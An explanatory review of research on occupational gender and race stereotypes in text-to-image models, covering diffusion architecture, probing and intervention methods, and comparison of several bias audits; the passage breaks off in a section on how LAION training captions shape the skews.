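# How text-to-image models encode occupational stereotypes in their latent spaces, and what this means for deployment

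## Latent spaces, occupational stereotypes and three kinds of evidence

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Examples include Stable Diffusion, FLUX, DALL-E and Qwen-Image, and advertisers, teachers and designers now use such models routinely. Many prompts, such as "a photo of a nurse", name a job but give no gender, race or age, yet the picture has to show somebody. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) used six publicly downloadable models to generate portraits of nurses, with 100 images per model for each of five prompt wordings. They labelled the 3,000 pictures by hand and found that all of them showed women.

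When a prompt names a job but not the person's gender, race or age, the image generator supplies those details. Explaining how it does this requires looking inside the generator, which consists of several networks joined together. Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) prefer the word "system" to "model" in *Stable Bias* because many components contribute to the final picture, and it is hard to tell which is responsible for a given bias.

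### From the prompt to the picture

Stable Diffusion follows a design called latent diffusion, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) named in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. A network called the text encoder first splits a prompt, such as "a photo of a nurse", into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. These vectors are the text embeddings. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, the text encoder comes from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Other systems use a text network called T5 or a full language model.

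The system also needs something to turn into a picture, and it starts from random numbers. These fill a small array called the image latent, rather than a grid of pixels. Rombach and colleagues first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses a picture into such an array and the other restores the picture from it. With a compression factor of eight per side, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each (786,432 numbers) shrinks to 64 by 64 positions with four values each (16,384 numbers). The system does all its drawing at this smaller size, which takes far less computation.

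A further network, the denoiser, does the drawing. To train it, developers take a picture from the training set, compress it to its latent z₀ and mix in random noise n. In the formula of Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, with z standing for the latent, the mixture is

zₜ = √αₜ · z₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · n

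Here t marks how far the noising has gone, and αₜ falls from nearly 1 (an almost clean latent) to nearly 0 (almost pure noise). At αₜ = 0.25, the mixture is 0.5 times the latent plus 0.87 times the noise. The denoiser receives the mixture, the value of t and the embeddings of the picture's caption, and predicts n, the added noise. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and true noise. This objective has no term for gender or race, but the word "nurse" in a caption makes some pictures more likely than others, and a denoiser whose predictions lean towards the more likely pictures will be closer to the true noise on average.

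Generation runs the process backwards. The denoiser receives pure noise together with the embeddings of "a photo of a nurse", and the system removes part of the noise that the denoiser predicts. This cycle repeats, typically some tens of times. A sampling rule called classifier-free guidance exaggerates the prompt's effect at each step. The autoencoder's decoder then converts the finished latent into pixels in one pass. With a deterministic sampler, the prompt and the starting noise together determine the picture, so pictures of nurses made from the same prompt differ only because their starting noise differs. A stereotype can therefore show only across many pictures made from different starting noise.

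Stable Diffusion 3 uses a simpler mixture. In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) mix the picture z₀ and the noise n along a straight line, zₜ = (1 − t) · z₀ + t · n, and train the network to predict n − z₀, the direction from the picture to the noise.

The newer models also differ in how the text reaches the image. Older models denoise with a U-Net, which passes the image through ever coarser layers to a narrow middle, the bottleneck, and then expands it again. At many layers, cross-attention gives each position in the image a weighted mixture of the prompt's embeddings. This changes the image but leaves the embedding of "nurse" as it was. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX instead use a multimodal diffusion transformer (MM-DiT), which cuts the latent into small patches, puts them in one sequence with the prompt's tokens,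 and lets every element of the sequence draw on every other. Esser and colleagues kept separate weights for text and image and joined the two only for this attention step. The vector for "nurse" therefore changes from layer to layer. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) infers that it comes to carry information about the half-finished image. In *FairFlow*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call MM-DiTs the prevalent design for current systems and point out that methods which correct bias at a U-Net's bottleneck or in its cross-attention do not carry over, because an MM-DiT has neither.

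### What "latent space" refers to

Papers on bias often describe a stereotype as being "in the latent space" of a model. The phrase can refer to at least four things in the system outlined above.

| Space | Contents for "a photo of a nurse" | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Text embeddings | One vector per token of the prompt | Prompt |
| Starting noise | A random array the size of an image latent | Random seed |
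| Image latents | The partly denoised array after each step | Prompt, seed, step |
| Denoiser activations | Intermediate values inside the denoiser | Prompt, seed, step, layer |

Haas and colleagues discuss two candidates for the name "latent space." One is the starting noise. The other, called h-space, is the set of activations at a U-Net's bottleneck across all denoising steps. Swapping the h-space activations of two generated portraits swaps the gender of the people but leaves the backgrounds unchanged. Findings about h-space apply to the older U-Net architecture and not to an MM-DiT, which has no bottleneck.

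An experiment unrelated to gender shows how much the choice of space matters. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, generated pictures with Stable Diffusion in 15 steps and trained simple classifiers to predict which pixels would belong to the main object or the background. They scored the predictions with the Dice coefficient, a measure of overlap where 1 is perfect. At step 5, classifiers that read the denoiser's activations reached 0.84, while a classifier that read the autoencoder's layer, which receives only the partly denoised latent, reached 0.15. By the last step the scores were 0.85 and 0.71. So at step 5 of the same run, the layout of the scene was clear in one of the model's "latent spaces" and nearly absent from another.

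*Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) compares gender-neutral prompts with masculine and feminine versions at each internal stage, and reports that the neutral prompts are closer to the masculine ones at every stage. This is a stronger result than a single similarity score from the text encoder would be.

### Stereotypes, perceived groups and baselines

A model has an occupational stereotype if changing only the job word in a prompt changes which group the people it draws tend to belong to. To test for one, an auditor replaces "nurse" with "surgeon", for example, and keeps the model, the rest of the prompt, the sampler settings and the random seeds fixed. If the share of women changes by more than chance would explain, the job word caused the change. Vandewiele and colleagues found that the share of men in Qwen-Image's pictures went from 0% for nurses to 100% for surgeons. A model that drew men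 in 80% of its pictures for every job would have a male default, but not an occupational stereotype in this sense.

The "group" needs a separate definition because a nurse in a generated image has no gender identity or ancestry. Luccioni and colleagues describe it in terms of visual features that viewers interpret as social markers. Perceived gender and perceived race are therefore labels that an annotator or a classifier attaches to a picture. Wan, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation*, reviewed 36 papers and found that they used the same concept of gender, though only six looked beyond two genders.

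Labelling methods introduce errors. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, used an automatic face classifier, and one of them checked only 50 of its labels by eye, agreeing with 48. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, labelled pictures with CLIP and kept only those to which CLIP assigned a gender with a probability of at least 0.9. This removes doubtful labels, but it also excludes anyone whose appearance is ambiguous. Stable Diffusion also uses CLIP's text encoder, so the labelling tool and the image generator share a component. Luccioni and colleagues avoided fixed labels by generating 2,040 pictures from prompts that named a gender and an ethnicity, sorting them by visual similarity into 24 clusters, and looking at which clusters the pictures of each profession fell into.

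Once the labels are in place, researchers need to decide what share would count as unbiased. The literature uses three baselines. The parity baseline is an equal share for each group, the workforce baseline is each group's share among people who hold the job, and the training-data baseline is each group's share in the pictures the model learned from. A skew larger than the one in the training pictures is called amplification. Seshadri and colleagues measure this as |G − 50| − |T − 50|, where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T is the percentage in the training pictures.

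Suppose a model draws women in 30% of its pictures of an invented job, kelp grader. That is 20 points below parity, but if women hold 30% of the real jobs, the model has no skew relative to the workforce. If women appear in 40% of the training pictures with "kelp grader" in the caption, the training data is 10 points below parity, and the formula gives 20 − 10 = 10 points of amplification. Now suppose that many of those captions say "female kelp grader", and that women appear in only 20% of the pictures whose captions, like the prompt, leave gender out. Compared with those pictures, the same 30% output share gives 20 − 30 = −10, which means the model has softened the pattern in its data.

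Something close to this happens with engineers. Seshadri and colleagues found that women appeared in 10% of Stable Diffusion's pictures of engineers. Women appeared in 25% of the training pictures of engineers, but in only 10% of those whose captions gave no gender. Gupta and Brown use a figure of 16% for women's share of US engineers. The model's output is therefore 40 percentage points below parity and 6 below the workforce figure. It amplifies the imbalance in its training data if all captions are counted, but reproduces it if only captions that give no gender are counted.

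Every baseline involves choices. Gupta and Brown matched the prompt "cleaner" to US labour statistics and had to combine janitors, about 29% of whom are women, with maids and housekeepers, at about 89%. They settled on 46% and advise caution with it. "Scientist" is 48% female as a broad category, but physicists are roughly 20% female and psychologists roughly 75%. A workforce baseline also applies to only one country and one year. US nurses are 87% women, so the six models that drew only women overshoot the American workforce by 13 points and parity by 50. The training-data baseline is the most useful for finding where a skew came from, but it is little help in judging whether the skew is acceptable, since a model that accurately reproduces a skewed dataset is still skewed. Measurement cannot settle which baseline to use. A publisher of careers leaflets for schools might reasonably want parity,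 while someone writing a labour-market report might want the workforce share.

### Outputs, readable activations and interventions

The most direct evidence of a stereotype is a skew in the outputs. An auditor generates many pictures per job, labels the people and compares the shares with a stated baseline. This evidence is the closest to what users see and requires no access to the model's internals, but it takes many pictures. With 100 per job, Gupta and Brown put the margin of error at about ten percentage points either way for shares near one half. Output evidence also does not show where the skew arises, since the text encoder, the denoiser and the sampling rule could each produce the same 3,000 pictures of female nurses. Commercial products add more uncertainty because they may rewrite the user's prompt before the model receives it. Vandewiele and colleagues studied only downloadable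 models for that reason.

A second approach tests whether group information can be read from the model's internal activations. Researchers usually train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts an attribute, such as the perceived gender of the person in the final picture, from the activations of one layer. A probe can show where in the network, and how early in denoising, the information is available. Its accuracy means little without a comparison, because a classifier can extract some information even from a network with random weights. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg made this comparison using a randomised copy of the denoiser, on which their probes scored at most 0.30 at the last step.

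Even a well-controlled probe establishes only a correlation. As Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*, researchers train the probe separately from the model, so the probe's success does not show whether the model uses the information the probe found. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, urge the same caution about drawing conclusions from the presence of information. In a synthetic test in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), a probe recovered a property with accuracy well above chance even though the property was random noise with respect to the model's task.

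Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches between what probes can read from a shape-counting vision network and what affects its answer. In the last layers, probes read the count from the patches containing the shapes with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing those activations with ones from another image left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, probes did poorly on the same patches, but replacing the activations changed the answer. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, report a similar gap in a language model that answers true or false. They split its activations into many small features and deleted some of them. This flipped 6% of answers when a probe relied on the deleted features but the model's answer was not especially sensitive to them, and up to 27% when the features mattered to both. Neither network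 generates images, so the figures do not transfer, but there is no obvious reason why an image generator would not have the same gap.

Detecting gender in the late activations with a probe also shows very little. If the finished picture shows a woman, that information must be somewhere in those activations, or the decoder could not have drawn her. How early the information appears and whether the job word caused it are more informative.

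Interventions test whether a model uses the information that probes find in its activations. Researchers change the activations while the picture is forming, keep the prompt and starting noise the same, and see whether the person changes. They may copy activations from another run, as in causal tracing, or add a vector that stands for an attribute, which is called steering. If the nurse changes from a woman to a man, the altered activations can influence perceived gender, which no probe could have shown. These results also need a control. When Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg altered activations to move an object within the picture, they gained partial control over its position. The overlap between its intended and actual positions had a median Dice score of 0.69, against 0.46 in the baseline condition.

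An intervention can also mislead. A large enough change may damage the picture or alter features that correlated with gender in the training data, such as clothing or age. Huang and Chang add that a successful swap does not reveal what the swapped activations contained, so they recommend using probes and interventions together. Even if a vector can turn female nurses into male ones, the word "nurse" may not ordinarily act through the same activations. To test this, researchers have to remove the suspected gender component from ordinary runs of the prompt and check whether the skew in the outputs shrinks.

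## What models draw when the prompt names only a job

Auditors give image generators prompts that name a job but not the person's gender, race or age. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi et al., 2023) compared Stable Diffusion's images with US labour statistics and found that the model exaggerated the imbalances in the real workforce. Luccioni and colleagues (2023) covered about 150 jobs and found that the images showed mostly men and white people. Later audits use the same method with different models, jobs, prompt languages and ways of labelling the images. Their results agree closely on a few jobs but differ on others by more than chance could explain.

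### Five open models and ten jobs

*T2IBias* (Sufian, Distante and colleagues, 2025) tested the five open models with the most "likes" on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models: Stable Diffusion 3.5, SDXL (a 2023 version of Stable Diffusion), FLUX.1-dev, Kandinsky 3.0 and Qwen-Image. Each prompt was "A photo of a" followed by one of ten jobs: corporate CEO, doctor, nurse, scientist, teacher, lawyer, engineer, caregiver, politician or journalist. Each model produced 100 pictures per job, for a total of 5,000 across the five models. Nine annotators from five racial backgrounds independently labelled every picture with one of two genders and one of seven racial groups. The study used the majority label and excluded pictures without one.

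Four of the models drew every nurse and caregiver as a woman, and SDXL drew nearly all of them as women. Qwen-Image and Kandinsky drew every CEO as a man, while 3% of FLUX's CEOs were women. Doctors, lawyers and politicians were overwhelmingly men, and most models drew teachers mainly as women. Scientists and journalists also leaned male, but less strongly.

The racial skews differ much more from model to model. The people SDXL drew were 76 to 95% white, depending on the job. Stable Diffusion 3.5 had the widest spread, with 60 to 85% of its people white, and 27% of its lawyers were Black. Kandinsky drew mostly white people in most jobs, but 75% of its caregivers were Black. Qwen-Image drew East Asian people in 95 to 99% of its pictures for nine jobs, but 98% of its politicians were white. Most of Qwen-Image's racial skew is therefore a default that hardly depends on the job. But replacing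 "lawyer" with "politician" changes the perceived race of almost everyone in its pictures, which is an occupational stereotype in the strict sense.

Sufian and colleagues write that the models "amplify" societal skew. Their audit doesn't compare the shares it reports with the workforce or the training data, so it can show how far those shares are from parity but not that the models amplify the skew.

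### Four generations of Stable Diffusion

Gupta and Brown compared generated pictures with the workforce and asked whether newer versions of Stable Diffusion do better than older ones. They tested versions 1.5, 2.1, SDXL and 3 Medium on 20 jobs, ten they classed as historically male and ten as historically female. Each model drew 20 pictures for each of five wordings per job, giving 8,000 pictures in total. DeepFace, an automatic face classifier, labelled each person as a man or a woman.

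They report two measures for each job:

stereotype score = |M − 50|

amplification gap = F − W

M and F are the percentages of men and women in the pictures, and W is the percentage of women in the US workforce. The stereotype score runs from 0 (an even split) to 50 (one gender only), regardless of which gender is in the majority. The amplification gap is negative when the percentage of women is lower in the pictures than in the actual job.

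Women make up 48% of scientists in the US statistics but only 1% to 18% of the scientists the models drew, depending on the version. The stereotype score therefore ranges from 49 down to 32, and the amplification gap from −47 to −30. Women are 82% of social workers in the workforce and 22% in the pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1, which is a gap of −60 points, though the paper prints −62. The stereotype score for the same pictures is only 28, less than the workforce's own distance from parity (32). Judged by that score alone, the model would appear to have made social work slightly more balanced, but it actually drew a mostly female occupation as mostly male.

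The name "amplification gap" can also mislead. A negative gap means that the images show fewer women than the workforce does, which can soften the stereotype in a job that women dominate. For example, 65% of the nurses Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew were women, compared with 87% in the workforce, a gap of −22 points. The images are therefore closer to parity than the profession is.

| Model | Men in all pictures | Mean stereotype score | Mean amplification gap | Mean gap in the ten historically female jobs |
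|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 | −27.1 | −41.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 | −27.6 | −39.8 |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 32.5 | −31.2 | −45.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 | −20.4 | −26.0 |

SDXL scores worst on every measure. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, in the last row, drew the fewest men but has almost the same stereotype score as version 1.5. It drew mostly women in seven of the ten historically female jobs, compared with two to four in earlier versions, while the share of pilots drawn as men rose from 80–88% to 98%. The newest version has a weaker male default but sorts men and women by job more sharply. Whether that counts as progress depends on the baseline, because its images are closer to the actual workforce than the oldest version's but, on average, no closer to parity.

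White people's share of the pictures rose from 56.7% to 62.0% over the four generations. Only 0.7% of all the people had the label "Indian".

### Changing the wording or the language

Each of these shares applies to a particular prompt wording. The nurse portraits from Vandewiele and colleagues are part of a larger test of the effect of wording, with 15,000 pictures covering five hospital jobs. The prompts asked for a photorealistic "portrait" of the person, either with no adjective before "portrait" or with one of four (aesthetic, beautiful, corporate, neutral).

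Adding "beautiful" to the plain prompt never raised the share of men and often lowered it a great deal. Men fell from 79% to 21% of the paramedics in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and from 72% to 15% of the hospital directors in HiDream-I1. The models treated the adjective as describing the person, although grammatically it describes the portrait.

The paper also concludes that the word "corporate" pushes the pictures towards men, but its own counts vary by model. In FLUX, the word raised the share of men among surgeons from 17% to 67%, and also raised it among directors, paramedics and cardiologists. In SDXL, it lowered the share of men in all four jobs. In HiDream, it cut the share of men among hospital directors from 72% to 25%. An adjective's effect in one model is evidently a poor guide to its effect in another. No adjective changed the gender of the all-female nurses or Qwen-Image's all-male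 surgeons.

The FLUX figures also qualify the *T2IBias* result for that model. With the plain prompt, FLUX drew women as 83% of surgeons, 80% of hospital directors and 96% of paramedics, whereas 97% of its CEOs in *T2IBias* were men. The *T2IBias* prompt was "corporate CEO", and "corporate" moves FLUX towards men. That word is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since even "corporate" portraits of hospital directors were 59% women. The job title probably explains most of it. Saying that FLUX "favours women" or "favours men" means little without listing the jobs.

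Gupta and Brown measured sensitivity to wording as the standard deviation of the male share across their five prompts, and found that it rose from 9.6 points in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 13.3 in 3 Medium. This is weak evidence that sensitivity increased, because with 20 pictures per wording, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 11 points when the true share is one half.

In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) generated 21,140 pictures for 151 jobs from English and German prompts, with four pictures per prompt. They used DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6.1, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, Playground v2.5 and FLUX.1-dev, and an automatic classifier assigned gender and ethnicity. Overall, DALL-E 3 drew men and women about equally often and FLUX drew more women than men, while the other three drew more than 55% men in both languages.

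Unlike most English job nouns, German ones are marked for gender, so a prompt that names only a job can still suggest a gender. The direct German prompt for an accountant uses "Buchhalter", a masculine noun that speakers also use generically. Playground and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew over 80% men for such prompts. The prompt language also affected perceived ethnicity. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's share of white faces rose from 68% with English prompts to 97% with German ones, while DALL-E 3's rose only from 43% to 46%.

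Klassert and colleagues score gender balance by the mean absolute deviation from an even split, where 0 is balanced and 0.5 means one gender only. DALL-E 3 had the lowest score, 0.195, and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium had 0.381. They note that no model reached their "random" baseline, but that baseline looks too strict for batches of four portraits. If each portrait were equally likely to show a man or a woman, the average deviation would be about 0.19. DALL-E 3's score may therefore be about as low as four pictures per prompt allow.

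*BAFIS* found no increase in bias relative to German employment statistics, which seems to contradict the large gaps that Gupta and Brown report relative to American ones. But the two comparisons are very different, and the *BAFIS* result is compatible with strong skews in single jobs. *BAFIS* compares broad sectors, such as technical work or health care, and in a sector average too many women in one job can cancel out too few in another. *BAFIS* also describes the match between its jobs and the official sectors as approximate. The German prompts include explicitly feminine nouns such as "Buchhalterin", which appear to count towards the sector totals.

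The same project collected votes from website visitors on 459 pairs of models. Voters ranked DALL-E 3 best of the five models on bias but worst on image quality, and ranked FLUX best on quality but second worst on bias. Based on these votes, a company that chose a model only for its visual appeal would have picked one of the more biased ones.

### Commercial generators

In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, Contreras (2025) sent 75 prompts to 13 commercial generators in July and August 2025. The prompts described people at work in 25 stereotypically male jobs, 25 stereotypically female jobs and 25 jobs with no strong gender association. Contreras used a language model to check whether each of the 965 resulting pictures showed a man. Contreras works for Aymara, the company that makes the test, and has not published the full set of prompts.

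| Type of job | Men in the pictures | Men in the US workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 93.0% | 81.1% |
| No strong association | 68.3% | 49.8% |
| Stereotypically female | 22.5% | 17.0% |

A general shift towards men fits all three rows better than the abstract's claim that the generators amplify occupational stereotypes relative to labour data. The claim holds for the male jobs, but in the female jobs the pictures contain slightly more men than the workforce does, so the stereotype is a little weaker than in reality. The shift also varied by product. Men made up 73% of the people drawn by Recraft V3, 67% for OpenAI's GPT Image 1, 52% for Google's Imagen 4 and 47% for Runway's Gen-4. Each product contributed at most 75 pictures, so small differences between them are weak evidence.

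For *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions*, Beldagli, Aydin and colleagues (2026) requested 100 single portraits for each of ten roles in anaesthesia, pain medicine and intensive care from DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6, Leonardo and Gemini, and two anaesthesiologists labelled the images. Men made up 68.5% of the people overall. Women averaged 25% across the three head-of-department roles and 35% across the other seven. Results for the same role often differed between products. Women were 14% of anaesthesia technicians in DALL-E 3 and 95% in Leonardo, and 2% of heads of anaesthesia in DALL-E 3 but 56% in Midjourney. When the prompt asked for ten people in one picture, Midjourney drew almost equal numbers of men and women.

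Audits disagree about the gender balance of DALL-E 3's images. *BAFIS* found it near balance, Beldagli and colleagues found between 0% and 29% women depending on the role, and *The Digital Mirror* (2025) found women in only 3.2% of its pictures for jobs that employ men and women about equally in Finland. Klassert and colleagues point out that DALL-E 3 automatically rewrites prompts before drawing. If that rewriting varies by date or by how the model is accessed, the model could behave quite differently from one audit to another, but none of these audits tests that explanation. They also used different jobs and worded their prompts differently.

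*The Digital Mirror* reports that a rival product, Ideogram, closely matched the gender split in the Finnish labour market. It drew women in 98% of pictures for jobs that are more than 90% female, 48% for balanced jobs and 8% for jobs that are less than 10% female. Ideogram would therefore pass an audit that uses the workforce as its baseline but fail one that requires parity in each job.

Two medical audits show how much the measured bias depends on the profession chosen. *Seeing Is Believing?* compared pictures of specialty doctors from Deep AI and Microsoft Designer with the National Health Service workforce in England. Men made up 82% of the pictured doctors but 47% of the workforce, and the tools drew too few women in 28 of 30 specialties. *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists* reports that men made up 69% of the generated pictures,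 slightly less than their 73% share of American ophthalmologists. A generator that defaults to men can therefore look accurate in a specialty that is still mostly male.

Models from different vendors have different gender defaults when the prompt names no job. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) prompted Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 with "a person", "someone" and two similar phrases, generating 3,200 pictures in all. Gemini drew mostly women and GPT Image mostly men. More than 96% of the people were white. An auditor who finds a skew towards women in Gemini's pictures of a job can therefore infer little about the effect of naming that job until they subtract Gemini's baseline skew.

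There is less evidence on the newest products. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reports that Midjourney drew a woman for 11 of 67 prompts that named only a job. US statistics include the share of women for eight of those 11 jobs, and women are the majority in seven of the eight. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) tested 27 generators, including GPT Image 2, Google's Nano Banana 2 and Midjourney v8, but they studied how attractive the faces were, and most of their prompts specified the person's sex. The job-by-job figures from the larger commercial audits date from mid-2025, and vendors have since replaced several of the models tested.

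### Why SDXL ranks both first and last

Sufian and colleagues rank SDXL first of five models for gender balance, but Gupta and Brown find it the most skewed of four.

The two audits conflict less than they seem to, because SDXL is the only model that appears in both. It could easily be better than Kandinsky, Qwen-Image, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 and also worse than Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and 3 Medium. A small difference can also decide such a ranking. When Vandewiele and colleagues compared SDXL with Stable Diffusion 3.5, the average shares of men differed by no more than five percentage points for any hospital job.

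The choice of jobs explains more of the difference between the audits. *T2IBias* highlights doctors and journalists as roles in which SDXL was somewhat more balanced, and neither is among the 20 jobs in the other audit. Historically female jobs such as social worker and hair stylist, which *T2IBias* did not test, contribute a lot to SDXL's poor average in that audit. *T2IBias* gives no formula for its ranking, so nobody can recompute it for another list of jobs.

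The two rankings could differ because the audits compared different models and covered different jobs. But that cannot explain why the audits report different figures for the same job, as they do most clearly for nurses.

| Audit | SDXL pictures of nurses | Wordings | Who labelled them | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufian and colleagues | 100 | 1 | Nine annotators | Close to 0% |
| Vandewiele and colleagues | 500 | 5 | The authors | 0% |
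| Gupta and Brown | 100 | 5 | DeepFace | 40% |

Prompt wording is an unlikely cause. One of the five prompts behind the 40% figure is "a photo of a nurse", which is essentially the *T2IBias* prompt. If that prompt produced no men, the other four would have to average 50% men to reach 40% overall. In the hospital study, none of the adjectives produced any men.

Image size is a more plausible explanation. Gupta and Brown generated SDXL's pictures at 512 by 512 pixels, while Vandewiele and colleagues used 1024 by 1024. A smaller size could change what the model draws or make faces harder to classify. But Gupta and Brown found 35 to 42% male nurses in all four of their models, including the older ones, and a problem specific to SDXL at a reduced size would not produce such similar figures in the other three.

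All four share the same labelling, so it is the most likely explanation. DeepFace was trained mainly on photographs of real people and may label some generated women as men. The manual check agreed with 48 of 50 labels, which is evidence against a massive error across all jobs. But nurses make up only one twentieth of the pictures, so an evenly spread sample of 50 would include just two or three of them, and the check could miss an error confined to a few occupations.

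The results for social workers are a further hint. DeepFace labelled most of SDXL's social workers as men, but the composite social worker in *GLEaN* (Ding, Bent and Wendell, 2026), also made from SDXL pictures, was a woman. *GLEaN* made one composite portrait for each role by aligning the faces from many pictures and taking the median value of every pixel. The composite nurse, receptionist and pharmacist were also women, while most of the other occupational composites were men. A composite does not show what percentage of the faces were men, and the alignment step discards faces in profile, but a batch with 80% men would be unlikely to blend into a woman's face.

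Nobody has settled the matter by having people relabel the disputed pictures, though this would be easy because Gupta and Brown have published their code and settings. Until someone does, the figures for historically female jobs, including social workers, deserve less confidence than those for programmers, engineers and construction workers. Nearly every label for those three jobs was male, so a moderate error would change little. The claim that SDXL is worse than its predecessors and successor depends heavily on the figures for historically female jobs.

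### What the pictures can show about latent space

*T2IBias* audits the images that generators produce and does not examine their latent space directly, although its subtitle refers to uncovering bias "encoded in the latent space." It infers that the learned representation holds the stereotype because the images are skewed even though the prompt gave no gender. Sufian and colleagues list their focus on outputs as a limitation and note that interpretability techniques could examine the latent space more directly.

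The paper's inference is sound up to a point. The researchers ran downloaded models themselves, so no vendor could have rewritten the prompts without their knowledge, as happens with DALL-E 3. The skew must therefore arise somewhere between the text encoder and the finished picture. But the paper describes latent space only as a compressed internal representation that mediates between text and image, which could mean the text embeddings, the image latents or the denoiser's activations.

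Qwen-Image drew 98% of politicians as white, but we can't tell why from the images alone. The text encoder might give "politician" an embedding close to those of Western names and places. Or the embedding might carry no such association, and the denoiser might have learned from captioned photographs that politicians are usually white. The sampling rule could also have amplified a modest preference from either source. To change the images, a developer would have to work on a different part of the system in each case.

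## How training images and captions teach a link between jobs and gender

A denoiser learns what politicians or engineers look like only from the captioned pictures in its training set, so researchers often start there when they want to explain a skew. They can do this for early versions of Stable Diffusion because its developers trained it on LAION-5B, a public collection of web images and their accompanying text. Because the denoiser learns from the captions as well as the images, it can be misleading to compare the share of women in the model's pictures of engineers with their share in all the training pictures of engineers.

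### Why captions that leave out gender matter most

Training minimises the squared error of the denoiser's noise predictions, so when several answers are possible, the best prediction is their average, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose 100 training pictures are captioned "a photo of an engineer", 90 of men and 10 of women. At the start of generation, the latent is almost pure noise and fits all 100 pictures about equally well, so the pictures of women get 10% of the weight in the average.

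As the noise recedes, the half-formed picture fits some of the 100 training pictures better than others, and the weights shift toward those. It has to fit the pictures of women nine times as well as those of men before the two groups count equally (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1), and from most starting noise it never does. A perfect denoiser, sampled in very small steps without guidance, would draw women from about 10% of starting points, which is their share in the data.

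Real denoisers can come close to reproducing each group's share of the data. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on celebrity portraits, without captions or guidance. They used the same classifier to label 10,000 generated faces and a set of real ones. For clear-cut attributes, including perceived gender, eyeglasses and hats, the generated and real shares differed by an average of 0.71 percentage points. For attributes that are a matter of degree, such as "young" or "smiling", the average difference was 3.25 points. Learning to denoise does not seem to exaggerate a group's share much by itself, at least for models trained on faces without text.

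The denoiser learns a different mix of people for different captions. The text encoder gives similar captions similar embeddings, so what the model draws for "a photo of an engineer" depends on many training captions that resemble it. A picture captioned "female engineer at her desk" mainly teaches the model what to draw when a prompt says "female engineer". When a prompt doesn't mention gender, the most relevant captions are those that don't mention it either.

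People mention gender more often in captions for some workers than for others. In LAION, Seshadri and colleagues found a gender word, a pronoun or a gendered first name in 68% of the captions of female mechanics but only 30% of those of male mechanics. Women made up 17.6% of their sample of mechanics. If those rates hold across the sample, women make up only about 9% of the mechanics whose captions don't indicate gender. The model learns to associate the other women with prompts that specify gender.

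The relation between the shares is a weighted average:

T = g · T₁ + (1 − g) · T₀

T is the percentage of a job's training pictures that show women, and g is the fraction of captions that give a gender. T₁ is the percentage of women in the pictures whose captions give a gender, and T₀ is the percentage in the rest. In the engineer example from Seshadri and colleagues, T is 25, T₀ is 10 and T₁ is 40, so g must be 0.5 (0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 10 = 25). If a model learned this data perfectly and the prompt gave no gender, it would show women in 10% of its pictures (T₀), not 25% (T).

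### Matching the training captions to the prompts

Seshadri and colleagues tested this explanation on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 with 62 jobs. Their four prompts asked for a photo of the person's face, a portrait photo, a photo of the person smiling and a photo of the person at work. Each model generated 500 images per job and prompt, or 124,000 in total. For the training data, they searched LAION's English captions for each job title and randomly sampled 500 examples. In a check on 200 images, 98% of CLIP's gender labels matched the majority view of seven human annotators.

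For each job and prompt, they calculated amplification as |G − 50| − |T − 50|, where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T is the percentage in the training pictures. In the engineer example, amplification is 40 − 25 = 15 points if T includes all training pictures of engineers, and 40 − 40 = 0 points if T includes only those whose captions give no gender.

They then averaged amplification over jobs and prompts for four different selections of training pictures:

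| Training captions selected | Amplification in version 1.4 (points) | Amplification in version 1.5 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random captions containing the job title | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| The same captions without those that give a gender | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| The 500 captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| The most similar captions without those that give a gender | 4.35 | 3.59 |

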